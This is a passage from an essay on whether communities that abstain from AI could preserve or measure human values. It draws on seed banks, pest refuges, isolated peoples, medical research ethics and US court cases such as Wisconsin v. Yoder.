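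Farms sometimes preserve more crop diversity than seed banks, and sometimes less. *Influence of ethnic traditional cultures on genetic diversity of rice landraces* compared 24 traditional kinds of rice collected from farms in southwest China in 2014 with samples stored since 1980. The farmed rice was 25% more diverse on average. *Conserving Plants in Gene Banks and Nature* reports the opposite for Moroccan barley, where samples stored since 1985 kept rare mildew-resistance genes that had disappeared from farms. Farmers could not have known which genes they would need later, so keeping the old seed was useful.

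### Refuges for pests

Bt crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants poisonous to certain insects. A few insects have genes that let them survive, and if only they reproduce, the crop soon stops working. Regulators therefore require many growers to plant a refuge of ordinary crop, where insects that the toxin can kill survive and breed. US rules for corn set these minimum shares:

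| Bt corn | Refuge in the Corn Belt | Refuge in cotton-growing areas |
|---|---|---|
| One toxin against the pest | 20% | 50% |
| Two or more toxins against the pest | 5% | 20% |

A refuge works only if its insects mate with the survivors from the Bt field. If an insect needs a resistance gene from both parents to survive the toxin, the offspring of a survivor and an ordinary refuge insect have only one copy, and the toxin kills them. If the two groups never met, the survivors would mate with each other and all their offspring would be resistant. US rules for corn borers therefore require the refuge to be within half a mile of the Bt field.

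The basic genetics shows how much time a refuge can buy. If one gene in 1,000 is initially the resistant version, insects mate freely and resistance has no cost, the resistant version reaches half of all copies after roughly this many generations:

| Refuge share | Generations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 20% | 260 |
| 50% | 1,000 |

For a pest with three generations a year, 260 generations is more than 80 years. But the result depends on the toxin killing insects that carry only one copy of the resistance gene. If 10% of them survive in the Bt field, a 20% refuge delays resistance by only about 17 generations, or less than six years.

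A refuge also depends on farmers who lose part of their crop to pests while everyone benefits from the delay in resistance. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, reported in *Complacency on the Farm* (2009) that about a quarter of Bt corn growers had broken at least one refuge rule the year before. In India, seed companies supplied ordinary cotton seed for refuges with the Bt seed, but many farmers didn't plant the refuges, and the pink bollworm became resistant. In Arizona, where most growers complied, the same pest stayed susceptible. This comparison fits the theory that refuges delay resistance but doesn't prove it, because the two places differ in many other ways.

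Some seed companies now mix 5% ordinary seed into each bag of Bt corn, so farmers can't skip the refuge. But this separates the refuge less well from the Bt crop, because caterpillars crawl between plants and pollen from Bt plants makes some kernels on ordinary plants toxic. Insects may then receive a partial dose of the toxin, which some of those with one copy of the resistance gene can survive.

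Ordinary fields also benefit from the Bt corn around them. William Hutchison and colleagues estimated in a 2010 paper in *Science* that, by suppressing the European corn borer, Bt corn had saved growers in five US states about $6.8 billion over 14 years, including about $4.3 billion for farmers growing ordinary corn. A researcher who compared pest damage in Bt fields with damage in neighbouring ordinary fields would therefore have underestimated the technology's effect. Refuges near Bt fields are especially exposed to this kind of leakage.

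Climate refugia are places that warm or dry more slowly than their surroundings, such as shaded valleys where cold air collects. Species can survive there after disappearing nearby, and may later spread again. Conservationists can protect such places, but they can't stop the climate inside them from changing. A remote town where AI arrives late may resemble a climate refugium more than a seed vault, because its remoteness slows the change without preventing it.

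### Text from before chatbots

People often compare text from before late 2022 with low-background steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, so steel made after the first nuclear tests in 1945 contained traces of radioactive fallout. Makers of sensitive detectors sought out older steel, some of it from sunken warships. In 2023, the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website named after this steel to list collections that AI text has not contaminated.

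These large collections include books digitised by Project Gutenberg, copies of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT, and a February 2020 snapshot of GitHub's public code. GitHub put the snapshot in the Arctic World Archive, in a disused mine on Svalbard. According to the FAO, official documents from an international treaty on crop genetic resources were deposited in the same archive in February 2026, the same week that the seed vault received new seeds.

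Spam programs, machine translation and early LLMs were already producing text before ChatGPT, so older text isn't entirely human-written. It can also disappear. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. New steel has become clean enough for most purposes since countries stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, but few people expect AI text to become rarer in the same way.

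In September 2024, Robyn Speer announced that she would stop updating wordfreq, her database of how often people use words in more than 40 languages. Its data end in 2021. She said that AI text had polluted the web with words such as "delve", that Twitter and Reddit no longer offered the data she had relied on, and that she didn't want her work mistaken for generative AI. Speer doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people had used language since 2021. The unscripted podcasts that Yakura and colleagues collected up to 2026 now provide some, though only for spoken English.

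Other researchers train language models only on old text. In 2025, a team including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced one family of such models, Ranke-4B. Each was trained on text up to a chosen year, the earliest being 1913. A user can ask about women's work or duty to parents and get an answer from a model whose training text doesn't include how those debates turned out. Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper in *PNAS* that psychologists could use historical models to study the attitudes of people who are no longer alive.

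Such models might help with a problem in the Fijian research, where the team had not asked about dieting before television arrived. A model trained on text up to 2021 could suggest how people at the time would have answered a question that no survey included. Researchers could first test it on questions that surveys did include. Even if it passed, its answers would be estimates based on what people published. A daughter who gave up work to nurse her father probably wrote less about family duty than the clergyman who praised her for it, and the difference would be greater in text from 1913.

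### What values lack that seeds have

A seed contains a plant's genetic instructions and can grow decades later if given soil and water. A written rule that children should care for their parents is a much less complete record. It doesn't show how siblings share the care at night, when a neighbour steps in, or how a father accepts help without feeling humiliated. People learn these things by living among others who do them. ICARDA needed expert growers even though its seeds were intact, so a community trying to revive a practice from documents would need far more help.

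Revival is possible, however. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries in which hardly anyone had grown up speaking it. But Jews had continued to pray, study and write in it throughout, so the revivers had more than an archive. Modern Hebrew also differs from ancient Hebrew. A revived value would probably change too, and people might reasonably prefer the newer version.

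Unlike seeds, people can also learn that they are being used as a reserve. Their consent would be needed, and they could refuse to take part, leave or change their minds. A community that knows outsiders admire its family life may start performing it for them. The vault's ownership rule may be what transfers best to human communities. A community could deposit recordings of its arguments and customs and keep the sole right to release them, as the Cherokee Nation did with its seeds.

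An archive's great advantage for measurement is that AI can't influence text that already exists, provided nobody alters it. But the archive doesn't change after 2022, so researchers who compared AI users with it would also attribute to AI any changes in values that would have happened anyway. They can use records from many earlier years to estimate how fast values were already changing, but not to tell whether a recession or a war would have changed that rate. A living group responds to such events, as a crop in the field responds to changes in its environment.

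### Contact and separation

A small refuge can protect a large Bt field because the toxin kills nearly everything on the Bt plants. In the example with one resistant gene in 1,000, a 20% refuge produces about 250,000 insects for every survivor from the Bt field. But AI users don't disappear from the population. If 5% of people were holdouts, users would outnumber them 19 to 1 and would probably influence them far more than the reverse.

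Even with equal numbers, contact that helps to preserve a value makes AI's influence on it harder to measure. Suppose AI lowers support for some value by 2 points a year among its users, and nothing else would have changed it. Users and holdouts start with equal support, and each year both groups close some share of the gap between them. After 20 years the changes, in percentage points, are:

| Share of the gap each group closes per year | Users | Holdouts | Difference-in-differences |
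|---|---|---|---|
| None | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| 5% | −28.8 | −11.2 | −17.6 |
| 20% | −22.5 | −17.5 | −5 |

With no contact between holdouts and users, a researcher would measure AI's effect exactly, but the holdouts would do nothing for the users. With the most contact, users' support would fall by 22.5 points, little more than half as much as with no contact, but the researcher would measure only 5 of those points. The holdouts would also have lost much of what they were supposed to preserve.

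Preserving and measuring also suit different kinds of group, so one answer is to use a separate group for each, much as farmers' fields and the vault preserve crops in different ways. Another is to survey a separated group and a group of AI users for several years, then encourage visits and exchanges so that the users can learn from the separated group. The reverse order wouldn't work, because nobody could restore the separation after the groups had learned from each other.

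## Isolated peoples and the ethics of keeping a group without AI

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Andaman Sea, are probably better insulated from AI than any other group. India forbids outsiders to land there, and no outsider is known to speak the islanders' language. The Marubo, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, asked for satellite internet and got it in 2023. Neither India nor the Marubo made these decisions to give outsiders a comparison group. Anyone who kept a group without AI for research would need a separate justification, and the ethics of medical trials gives some idea of what it would have to include.

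### The island that India leaves alone

India once sought contact with the islanders. Government teams began landing every month in 1981 to "pacify" them with coconuts, metal and cloth, according to Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples' rights. M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey of India told The Hindu that all such expeditions ended after 1996. But Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* says the anthropologist Anstice Justin took part in authorised visits until 2004.

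Contact had been disastrous elsewhere in the islands. Minority Rights Group reports that the Great Andamanese fell from 5,000 people to 36 in a century, and that a policy of "friendly contact" exposed the islands' tribes to diseases against which they had no immunity. Sasikumar and his colleagues have drafted a "hands-off, eyes-on" policy for North Sentinel, under which patrols keep poachers and visitors away and officials don't intervene in the islanders' lives. Its justification is the islanders' survival, their right to their territory and their evident wish to be left alone. The draft does mention gathering knowledge about them, but with minimal or no interference.

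Outsiders can learn very little under that rule. After a forest fire in 2014, a team that included Sasikumar flew over the island and sailed around it, and saw 16 healthy-looking people on the shore. Estimates of the population range from 50 to 150, and outsiders don't know what the islanders call themselves. Researchers couldn't ask the islanders about their values without contact that might kill the islanders. The answers would also reveal almost nothing about the effects of chatbots, because the islanders' lives differ from a chatbot user's in nearly every other way.

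Justin now argues in Boursorama's *Inde* (2026) that organised contact should resume, because people are competing to land on the island and nothing else can protect the islanders from them. In 2025 an American who wanted to become a YouTube star got ashore and left a coconut and a can of fizzy drink. Survival International replies that the islanders have made it clear they don't want contact. Better patrols would deal with intruders without the infection risk of organised contact, so Justin's argument depends on patrols failing.

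Manish Chandi, who spent decades working with tribes in the islands, gives another reason to respect their autonomy. In Mongabay's *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), he says the tribal reserves hold some of the region's richest biodiversity. But protection that depended on this benefit to outsiders could end when outsiders found something they wanted more. On Great Nicobar, a government development project overlaps the home of the Shompen, another isolated people, who haven't consented to it. A community protected only as a reference population would be just as vulnerable once researchers lost interest.

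### Brazil's no-contact policy

Brazil has 114 records of isolated peoples, all in the Amazon, according to Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia*. The government doesn't seek contact with them and tries to protect their land so that they can stay isolated if they choose. In June and July 2026, agents of Funai, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, spent 60 days marking the borders of a 411,000-hectare territory for the Kawahiva, as Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026) reports.

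On 16 November, about 20 isolated Awá people approached a village of the Guajajara, another Indigenous people, in Maranhão, Brazil. They asked for yams, took them and went back into the forest. Villagers thought some of the children and older people looked very thin. Illegal loggers, hunters and ranchers have been invading the territory, so the Awá may have been hungry. But Sarah Shenker of Survival International says in Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) that nobody can know without hearing from the Awá. The Guajajara couldn't ask them because the two groups didn't understand each other's languages.

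Funai and the health service sent staff to the area and prepared for an emergency. The government said that one approach by the Awá didn't mean they had given up isolation. This is probably the right presumption, but people hiding from armed loggers aren't choosing isolation freely. Respecting their choice therefore includes removing the loggers.

Isolation also needn't rule out medical help. Amazonas Agora's *Jornada extraordinária* tells of two isolated Awá sisters, Jakarewyj and Amakaria, who caught influenza and tuberculosis after loggers had surrounded them. A helicopter took them to hospital in the city of São Luís, where they recovered, and they chose to return to the forest. The account comes from Survival International, which has a position to defend, but it describes people who saw some of life outside the forest before deciding.

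### The Marubo and their antennas

About 2,000 Marubo live in the Javari Valley. NZ Herald's reprint of a New York Times report says that Marubo leaders became interested in the internet and asked Enoque Marubo, who had lived partly in the city, how to get it. He and a Brazilian activist wrote to more than 100 members of Congress, and an American donor eventually supplied 20 Starlink antennas. The Marubo could now call for help after a snake bite and talk by video to relatives far away.

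They also began to disagree about it. Enoque said the internet had at first disrupted hunting and fishing, and that villagers who don't hunt, fish and plant don't eat. Global News reports that leaders limited access to two hours in the morning and five in the evening, but allowed it all day on Sunday. Alfredo Marubo, who leads an association of villages, was especially troubled by young men sharing pornography. Rede Onda Digital reports that an elderly woman complained about the internet's effects, then begged people not to take it away. An outsider who refused the antennas to preserve Marubo culture would have overruled both her and Enoque.

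The Marubo case is less useful for measurement than it first appears. As 404 Media points out, the Marubo were already using the internet before Starlink, so a record of their lives just before Starlink would not show life without the internet.

The press coverage caused a second dispute. The Times report mentioned pornography only briefly, but other outlets wrote that the tribe had become addicted to it. Xataka On reports that the Times counted more than 100 websites repeating the claim and published a denial. In May 2025 the tribe sued the Times, TMZ and Yahoo for at least $180 million each, saying the coverage had portrayed the Marubo as unable to handle basic exposure to the internet. According to The Independent, the tribe also said the reporter had spent less than 48 hours in the village, though he had written that he spent a week with the tribe. Luna (2025) reports in *Judge dismisses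 Indigenous Amazon tribe's lawsuit against The New York Times* that a California judge dismissed the claims against the Times and TMZ in September 2025.

Whatever the legal merits, the false story affected all 2,000 Marubo, including those who had never met the reporter. A reference population would face the same risk every time researchers published a result about it. One person's consent to an interview doesn't cover harm to other people's reputations, so researchers would also need the community's agreement, and the community should probably have a right to reply before publication.

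### What medical trials require

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It enrolled about 600 men, about 400 of them with the disease, and told them they were being treated for "bad blood". One early excuse was that the men were so poor they would have gone untreated anyway. Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the researchers kept it from the men until a journalist exposed the study in 1972.

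*AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Tuskegee and the Nazi medical experiments led to modern rules for research on people. Participants must know what the study involves, consent to it, and be free to withdraw. The study also requires equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which option is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group, so one researcher's hunch doesn't remove it. Researchers must stop the study when one group is clearly worse off.

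Consent to going without AI is hardest to get from the people who would be most useful as a reference population, those who have never used it. They would need an explanation of what they were giving up, and a good explanation would include trying it, which could influence them. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year knows what she is giving up, but it may already have influenced her. The Sentinelese can't consent to anything outsiders propose, which rules them out as research subjects.

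Equipoise depends on what people use AI for. Nobody knows whether chatbots make people's values better or worse, and a randomised trial found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely. Asking informed adults to give up AI for ordinary conversation therefore seems acceptable. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* describes generative AI as an experiment on society without formal checks. On that view, AI's users most need ethical protection, and people who abstain have declined to take part in the experiment.

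Medicine is different because little uncertainty remains about some uses of AI. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but asking a town to refuse such screening for twenty years would be uncomfortably close to Tuskegee. The study wouldn't need to ask this, because a holdout could allow software that marks suspicious spots on scans, which is unlikely to change what a patient thinks she owes her father. It could still exclude chatbots that discuss whether he should accept another operation, since they could well change her view. This arrangement would let in a little AI influence through the permitted software.

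Whether a community can get emergency help without also getting AI depends on the equipment. The Marubo use the same antenna to call for help after a snake bite and to reach the rest of the internet. Anyone sponsoring a community without AI would have to pay for emergency communications and doctors who don't rely on general chatbots, so that abstaining didn't mean worse care.

Schooling is harder because teaching a child often involves shaping her values. The evidence about learning is also mixed. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, students who attended after-school sessions with a chatbot gained about 0.3 standard deviations in six weeks, but the comparison students had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the added hours and teachers' attention. Equipoise still seems reasonable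 for AI tutoring in general, but it could disappear within a few years, and a child who had fallen behind by then couldn't repeat those years.

Researchers would therefore need to decide in advance what would make them stop. They should base that decision on welfare, such as health, literacy or income, and not on values, because the study is meant to measure changes in values. They would also have to avoid false alarms. If they tested the accumulating data once a year for twenty years at the usual 5% threshold, they would have about a one in four chance of finding a difference at least once when none existed. Medical trials handle this by setting a stricter threshold for early checks and having an independent committee carry them out. Independence would matter a great deal here because an AI-free community becomes rarer and more informative every year, which gives the researchers who study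 it a growing reason to keep it going.

If the holdouts were worse off, researchers would have a duty to tell them and offer help, including access to AI, but this wouldn't justify forcing AI on them. Researchers would also have a duty to warn AI users if the users were worse off.

### Four ways to have a group without AI

Of the ways to keep a group without AI, protecting one that already abstains deprives people of the least. A government could require banks and schools to keep serving people who don't use chatbots, much as Brazil marks the borders of isolated peoples' land without telling them how to live. The best reason to protect such a group is that its members already want to live this way, which would justify the protection even if no researcher ever visited. But the decision to abstain may be the leaders' rather than the members'. Protecting a Haredi community's right to refuse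 AI, for example, could strengthen the rabbis who punish members for using it.

Payment can bring in people who have no such tradition. Adults often accept money for inconvenient work, and a volunteer who understands the terms has agreed to them, unlike a member of an isolated tribe. But people who need the money are the most likely to accept, so poorer people could bear the burden of producing knowledge that benefits everyone. Long contracts make this worse. An AI-free village that paid its residents only after ten years would pressure them to stay, because anyone who left early would get nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration advises that payment should build up as a study proceeds and not depend on finishing it.

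Randomly assigning some volunteers to go without AI for a limited time gives the best evidence of AI's effects. It is also fair, in that every volunteer has the same chance of being chosen. However, the time limit that makes the trial acceptable also keeps it from detecting slow changes in values, and extending it to twenty years would bring back the problems of long contracts. Randomly assigning whole towns would show more about shared habits, but it would include residents who had never volunteered.

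Preventing adoption means keeping AI from people who want it. The most serious argument for doing so is that lock-in could trap everyone, including the holdouts' own grandchildren, in a mistaken view, and a few people's loss might be small compared with that. This argument needs good evidence that lock-in is likely and that this group could help to prevent it. In the model of the feedback loop, ten holdouts among a hundred people could not prevent it. Keeping AI from the group would definitely wrong some people, by denying them something they want so that others could learn from them, in return for an uncertain benefit.

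An Indian case unrelated to research shows how outside control can harm an isolated group. In 1980 the state government of Madhya Pradesh banned outsiders from entering Abujhmad, a forest where Maoist insurgents had taken refuge, and the ban lasted until 2009. Sharma's *A forest in wait* describes residents who still cross the Kotri river in leaky old wooden boats. The river is too high to cross for five months of the year, and residents have asked for a bridge for years without getting one. The insurgency and official neglect probably did as much harm as the ban. Still, an outsider looking from a distance could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the residents preferred isolation.

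A community may also restrict itself. The Marubo leaders' limits on internet hours stop some members from going online when they want, but the people who made the rule live under it and can change it. Such rules are easier to defend than a ban from outside, if members have a say and can leave.

### Children and the right to leave

A child born into a holdout is the ideal subject for measurement, since AI may have had no direct part in forming her values, but she also has the least say in whether she takes part. Her parents could agree on her behalf, as parents do for some medical research. In such research, however, parents can normally accept only limited risks for a child who won't benefit, and researchers also seek the child's own agreement once she is old enough to give it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case about Amish schooling, one justice similarly argued that the children's own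 wishes should be considered.

Parents already decide much about how their children grow up, and those who keep chatbots out of the house don't have to justify it to a research committee. But if a study pays a mother $40 a week for each child who doesn't use AI, she has a reason unrelated to her son's welfare to refuse him a chatbot. Researchers could avoid this by not paying for children to abstain and by funding good schools whether or not families stay in the study.

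How much a child loses also depends on what she can recover later. An adult who has never used a chatbot can probably learn to use one in a few days, but she can't quickly make up for a poor education. An adult who grew up with AI can never find out what she would have valued without it. Parents therefore have some reason to delay a child's use of AI, as long as she learns enough without it to have real choices at 18.

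She must also be able to act on those choices. Leaving takes money, qualifications and somewhere to go, and it may mean losing her family. A sponsor could set up a fund that pays each young adult the same amount whether she stays or leaves. The Awá sisters went back to the forest, so a right to leave should include a right to return, even though a returning member might bring AI's influence with her.

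Free exit makes a comparison weaker. If 3% of the remaining members left each year and started using AI, only 54% would remain after 20 years. As with the Amish divisions, researchers would have to keep surveying the leavers too. If AI's full effect was 12 points and leavers showed all of it, the average difference between the original group and lifelong users would shrink to about 6.5 points. Detecting the smaller difference as reliably would take more than three times as many people. Researchers can make up for this by recruiting a larger group at the start, so they needn't stop anybody from leaving. Some leavers won't want researchers to follow them, though, and they have a right to refuse that too.

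### A galaxy without AGI

The forum proposal *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* is based entirely on individual choice. It says that each living person could give rise to a unique set of projects, traditions and ways of thinking, which deserves more respect than the lives of merely possible people. People who chose to live in the AGI-free galaxy wouldn't have to be useful to anyone outside it. Outsiders would not intervene even if the residents wasted their resources, became fascist or were about to kill themselves with an engineered disease.

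A promise never to help takes non-interference further than Brazil or India does. Funai sends doctors when isolated people may be starving, and Indian officials checked on the islanders after a fire. Such a promise is hard to reconcile with the respect for persons that motivates the proposal, especially where residents' children are concerned. People alive now would make the choice, and those born later would have no way out of a galaxy that nothing outside can reach. One variant would ban AI for only 100 or 1,000 years, which would leave later generations more freedom but wouldn't help a child born in the first decade.

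One reader who replied to the proposal worried that humanity might split into a million or more galaxies according to how much AI people wanted, and lose its unity. The reader preferred to shield people from AI while keeping them among other humans. That would make leaving much easier, but it would also let AI influence them through other people.

Another variant would copy each willing person; one copy would move to the AGI-free galaxy and the other would stay behind. The two would begin with the same memories and values, so self-selection couldn't explain any later difference between them. But the proposal suggests choosing a galaxy so far away that its residents could never see what happened elsewhere, and at that distance nobody outside could see how the residents had changed either.

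## Wisconsin v. Yoder and the authority of a small minority

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't force Amish parents to send their children to high school. The ruling is one of the strongest legal protections a community has won for keeping its children away from the majority's values. But a reference population that acts as a check on decisions also needs a say in how other people live, which the ruling didn't give the Amish.

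### The case against three fathers

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, who were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to a related church, stopped sending their children after eighth grade. The children, Frieda Yoder, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, were 14 or 15. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each. The fathers argued that the law violated their right to practise their religion. Wisconsin's supreme court agreed, and the state appealed to the US Supreme Court.

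Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion accepted the fathers' view that high schools encouraged competition and worldly success, while the Amish wanted their teenagers to learn humility, manual work and life in a close community. John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish society, had testified that compulsory high school could harm the children psychologically and eventually destroy the Amish church community.

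Wisconsin wanted schooling to produce citizens who could take part in politics and support themselves. Burger replied that one or two more years of school would add little, because the Amish already supported themselves, obeyed the law and refused public welfare, and their children learned farming and housework at home after eight years of ordinary schooling.

This reasoning was weakest for children who later left the Amish. Burger called the state's worry about them speculative, because nobody had shown that their schooling made them a burden on society. Justice Byron White thought the case was closer than Burger did. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, notes White's point that many Amish children left as adults and had to make their way in the wider world. White wrote that some might want to become computer programmers.

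Burger also defended unusual ways of life in general. He wrote, as quoted on the site WIST, that "There can be no assumption that today's majority is 'right'" and the Amish wrong. He recalled that religious orches which withdrew from the world had preserved important Western values in the Middle Ages. This resembles the case for using a reference population to preserve values, but Burger didn't rest the decision on it and insisted that the fathers' objection had to be religious. If they had only rejected modern values, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, they would have lost. Most people who don't use chatbots therefore couldn't rely on *Yoder*, because the major reason they most often gave Pew was lack of interest.

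### The children nobody asked

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Justice William O. Douglas agreed with the other justices only about Jonas Yoder, whose daughter Frieda had testified that attending high school was against her own religious beliefs. The court had not heard from Vernon Yutzy or Barbara Miller, and Douglas wanted to find out what they thought. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that staying out of school could permanently end that hope. According to Foster (2009), three colleagues explicitly disagreed with him. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents'.

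Stewart was right about the record, but it contained no testimony from two of the three children. Frieda, who did testify, may not have felt free to disagree with her father, who was a defendant. Anyone who consults a community about AI could miss its members' views in the same way, because a bishop or a rabbi will usually speak for it. Researchers should adopt Douglas's approach and ask members, including teenagers, separately and in private before treating a leader's statement as the community's view.

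### A right to refuse

*Yoder* let Amish parents keep their own children out of high school and left high school unchanged for everyone else. Ten years later the Court made this limit explicit in the case of Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter who had refused to pay Social Security taxes for his Amish employees. Burger, again writing for the Court, said that people who choose to go into business may not impose the limits they accept for themselves on the laws that bind everyone else in that business.

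In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Yoder* to parents of many faiths. Schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters for young children, then stopped letting parents withdraw their children from the lessons. The Court ruled 6–3 that parents with religious objections could withdraw their children while the case continued. The majority held that *Yoder* "embodies a principle of general applicability", although lower courts had treated it as a special case about the Amish. Under the majority's test, a school burdens parents' religious freedom if its teaching would substantially interfere with their child's religious development, even if the school describes the lessons as mere exposure to ideas.

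Religious parents could try the same argument against a compulsory AI tutor. They would have to show what the tutor tends to teach, which is harder than showing a judge a storybook because the tutor's answers vary.

The Maryland parents won advance notice and permission to take their own children out of the lessons, and the schools could keep using the books. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that schools might drop contested material for everyone to avoid managing opt-outs, which would give some parents a veto in practice. The school board had already said it couldn't accommodate the growing number of requests without seriously disrupting classes. A right to refuse can therefore affect other people once enough families use it.

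*Miller v. McDonald* (2026) shows another limit. New York ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after the worst US measles outbreak in more than 25 years. The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting pupils without proof of vaccination or a medical exemption. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against the Amish. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*, and in June 2026 the Second Circuit ruled against them again.

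An unvaccinated child can infect other people, but a child who doesn't use a chatbot puts nobody else at risk. In this respect, refusing AI is much more like refusing high school than refusing a vaccine. A religious community would therefore have a fairly good claim to keep chatbots from its own children, but no claim to decide whether other people's children use them.

### Four roles for an abstaining group

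A group that influences rules for other people needs some other basis for its authority. Existing institutions offer four models, from weakest to strongest:

| Role | Existing parallel | What it can do | Why people accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The UK's Climate Change Committee | Publish advice that ministers must answer | Expertise |
| Alarm | An ombudsman | Investigate complaints and recommend remedies | Independence from the officials it investigates |
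| Delay | The House of Lords | Hold up most bills for about a year | Experience, and the elected house wins in the end |
| Veto | Judicial review by US courts | Refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution | The people adopted the constitution and can amend it |

British ministers who set an emissions limit that differs from the Climate Change Committee's advice must explain why. A similar rule could require a regulator considering AI companions for old people to publish what a reference population thinks about family duty, and to explain why it did or didn't act on those views. The group's claim to be heard would rest on its members' experience of caring for, say, a frail father when nobody in the family consults a chatbot.

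An alarm requires somebody to investigate but doesn't determine the outcome. In March 2024 the UK's parliamentary ombudsman recommended compensation for women whom the government had failed to inform properly about a rise in their pension age. Ministers refused that December. In the European Union, the European Commission must review a proposed law if national parliaments with a third of the available votes object that the matter should be left to member states. Parliaments reached this threshold three times between 2012 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew one of the proposals. An alarm for a reference population could also have a fixed threshold, such as a gap of a certain size between its answers and those of AI users.

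Delay gives people time to notice a mistake, but it can also prolong an injustice. The House of Lords held up a bill to give gay men in Britain the same age of consent as everyone else, and the bill became law in 2000 without the Lords' agreement. An AI-free community might use a delaying power the same way, since many such communities hold traditional views on sex and family.

A veto is the hardest role to justify giving an AI-free village. American judges who strike down a law must explain how it conflicts with a constitution. Elected presidents choose federal judges, and the Senate confirms them. The village would have no comparable text to enforce, and nobody outside it would have chosen its residents.

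### The democratic objection

The legal scholar Alexander Bickel coined the term "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962) for the problem that judges overrule the representatives of people living now when they strike down a law. Bickel still defended judicial review, partly because he thought judges had "the leisure, the training, and the insulation" to think carefully about principles, but a reference population has at most the insulation.

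The difficulty is much greater for a small community than for a court. Suppose a country has 50 million voters, and a community of 5,000 of them can veto rules on AI by majority vote. Then 2,501 people could block a rule that the other 49,997,499 wanted, which equal votes are supposed to prevent. The community might have better judgment than everyone else, but many groups believe that about themselves, and voting lets people decide without first agreeing on who is wisest.

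### How much an independent witness adds

One reply is that a small group's testimony may deserve more weight than the group's size alone would give it. If ten employees repeat their manager's account of an accident, a passer-by who saw it may be more informative than all ten. The formula for the effective number of AI models also applies to people, but only for questions with a right answer, such as how lonely people in care homes are.

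If people who use the same chatbot make errors with an average correlation of 0.5, ten of them count as 1.8 independent sources, a hundred as 1.98, and a million as slightly fewer than two. If one holdout is as accurate as each of them but makes unrelated errors, the best estimate would give two thirds of the weight to the million users' combined view and one third to the holdout's.

That is a strong reason to listen to her. But it depends on her errors being independent, and a community's members may share errors too:

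| Added to a million AI users | Weight of the holdouts in the best estimate |
|---|---|
| One independent holdout | 33% |
| 5,000 holdouts, correlated at 0.5 with each other and unrelated to users | 50% |
| 5,000 holdouts, correlated at 0.9 with each other and unrelated to users | 36% |
| 5,000 holdouts, correlated at 0.5 with each other and with users | 0.5% |

If the holdouts are as correlated with one another as the users are, they also count as at most two sources. The two groups then deserve equal weight, so the argument gives no reason to side with the holdouts when the groups disagree. If the holdouts are also as correlated with the users, perhaps because of leakage, they add almost nothing, and their weight falls to their share of the population. Lower accuracy would also reduce their weight. If the lone holdout's typical error were twice a user's, her weight would fall from a third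 to a ninth.

None of this supports giving holdouts extra votes, because a vote is both an estimate of the right answer and an equal share in making the rules the voter must live under. If votes followed the formula, a million AI users would have two votes between them while a hermit would have one, and a congregation would lose votes whenever its members came to agree with their preacher.

### A majority judging its own influences

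Another reply is that a majority whose views AI has shaped shouldn't be the judge of that influence. If chatbots persuaded people that relying on chatbots was harmless, most would probably vote that way in a referendum.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem. By the early 1960s Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts for 60 years, although many people had moved to the cities. The legislators who could have changed the map owed their seats to it. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court allowed voters to challenge the map in federal court. The legal scholar John Hart Ely developed this idea in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), arguing that judges should step in mainly when the political process can't correct itself.

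In the 1964 districting cases, the Court required districts with roughly equal populations, which gave city voters equal power rather than control over the countryside. If AI had distorted a majority's views, the equivalent remedy would be to help people form their own, for example by holding a long public debate without AI before a vote. Letting the Amish decide would replace one distortion of equal votes with another.

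The argument about shaping also applies to everyone. Schools, parents and television shape people's values, and the rabbis who ban AI strongly influence a Haredi child's view of it. Holdouts also have a stake in the answer, because people who have given up a useful tool for years have some reason to conclude that it is harmful.

### Distortion or moral progress

A gap between the two groups doesn't show which one has changed for the worse. In Jensen and Oster's study of rural India, women in villages that gained cable television found wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations. If villages without cable had been the official reference population, their disagreement would have counted as a warning about a change that most people would welcome.

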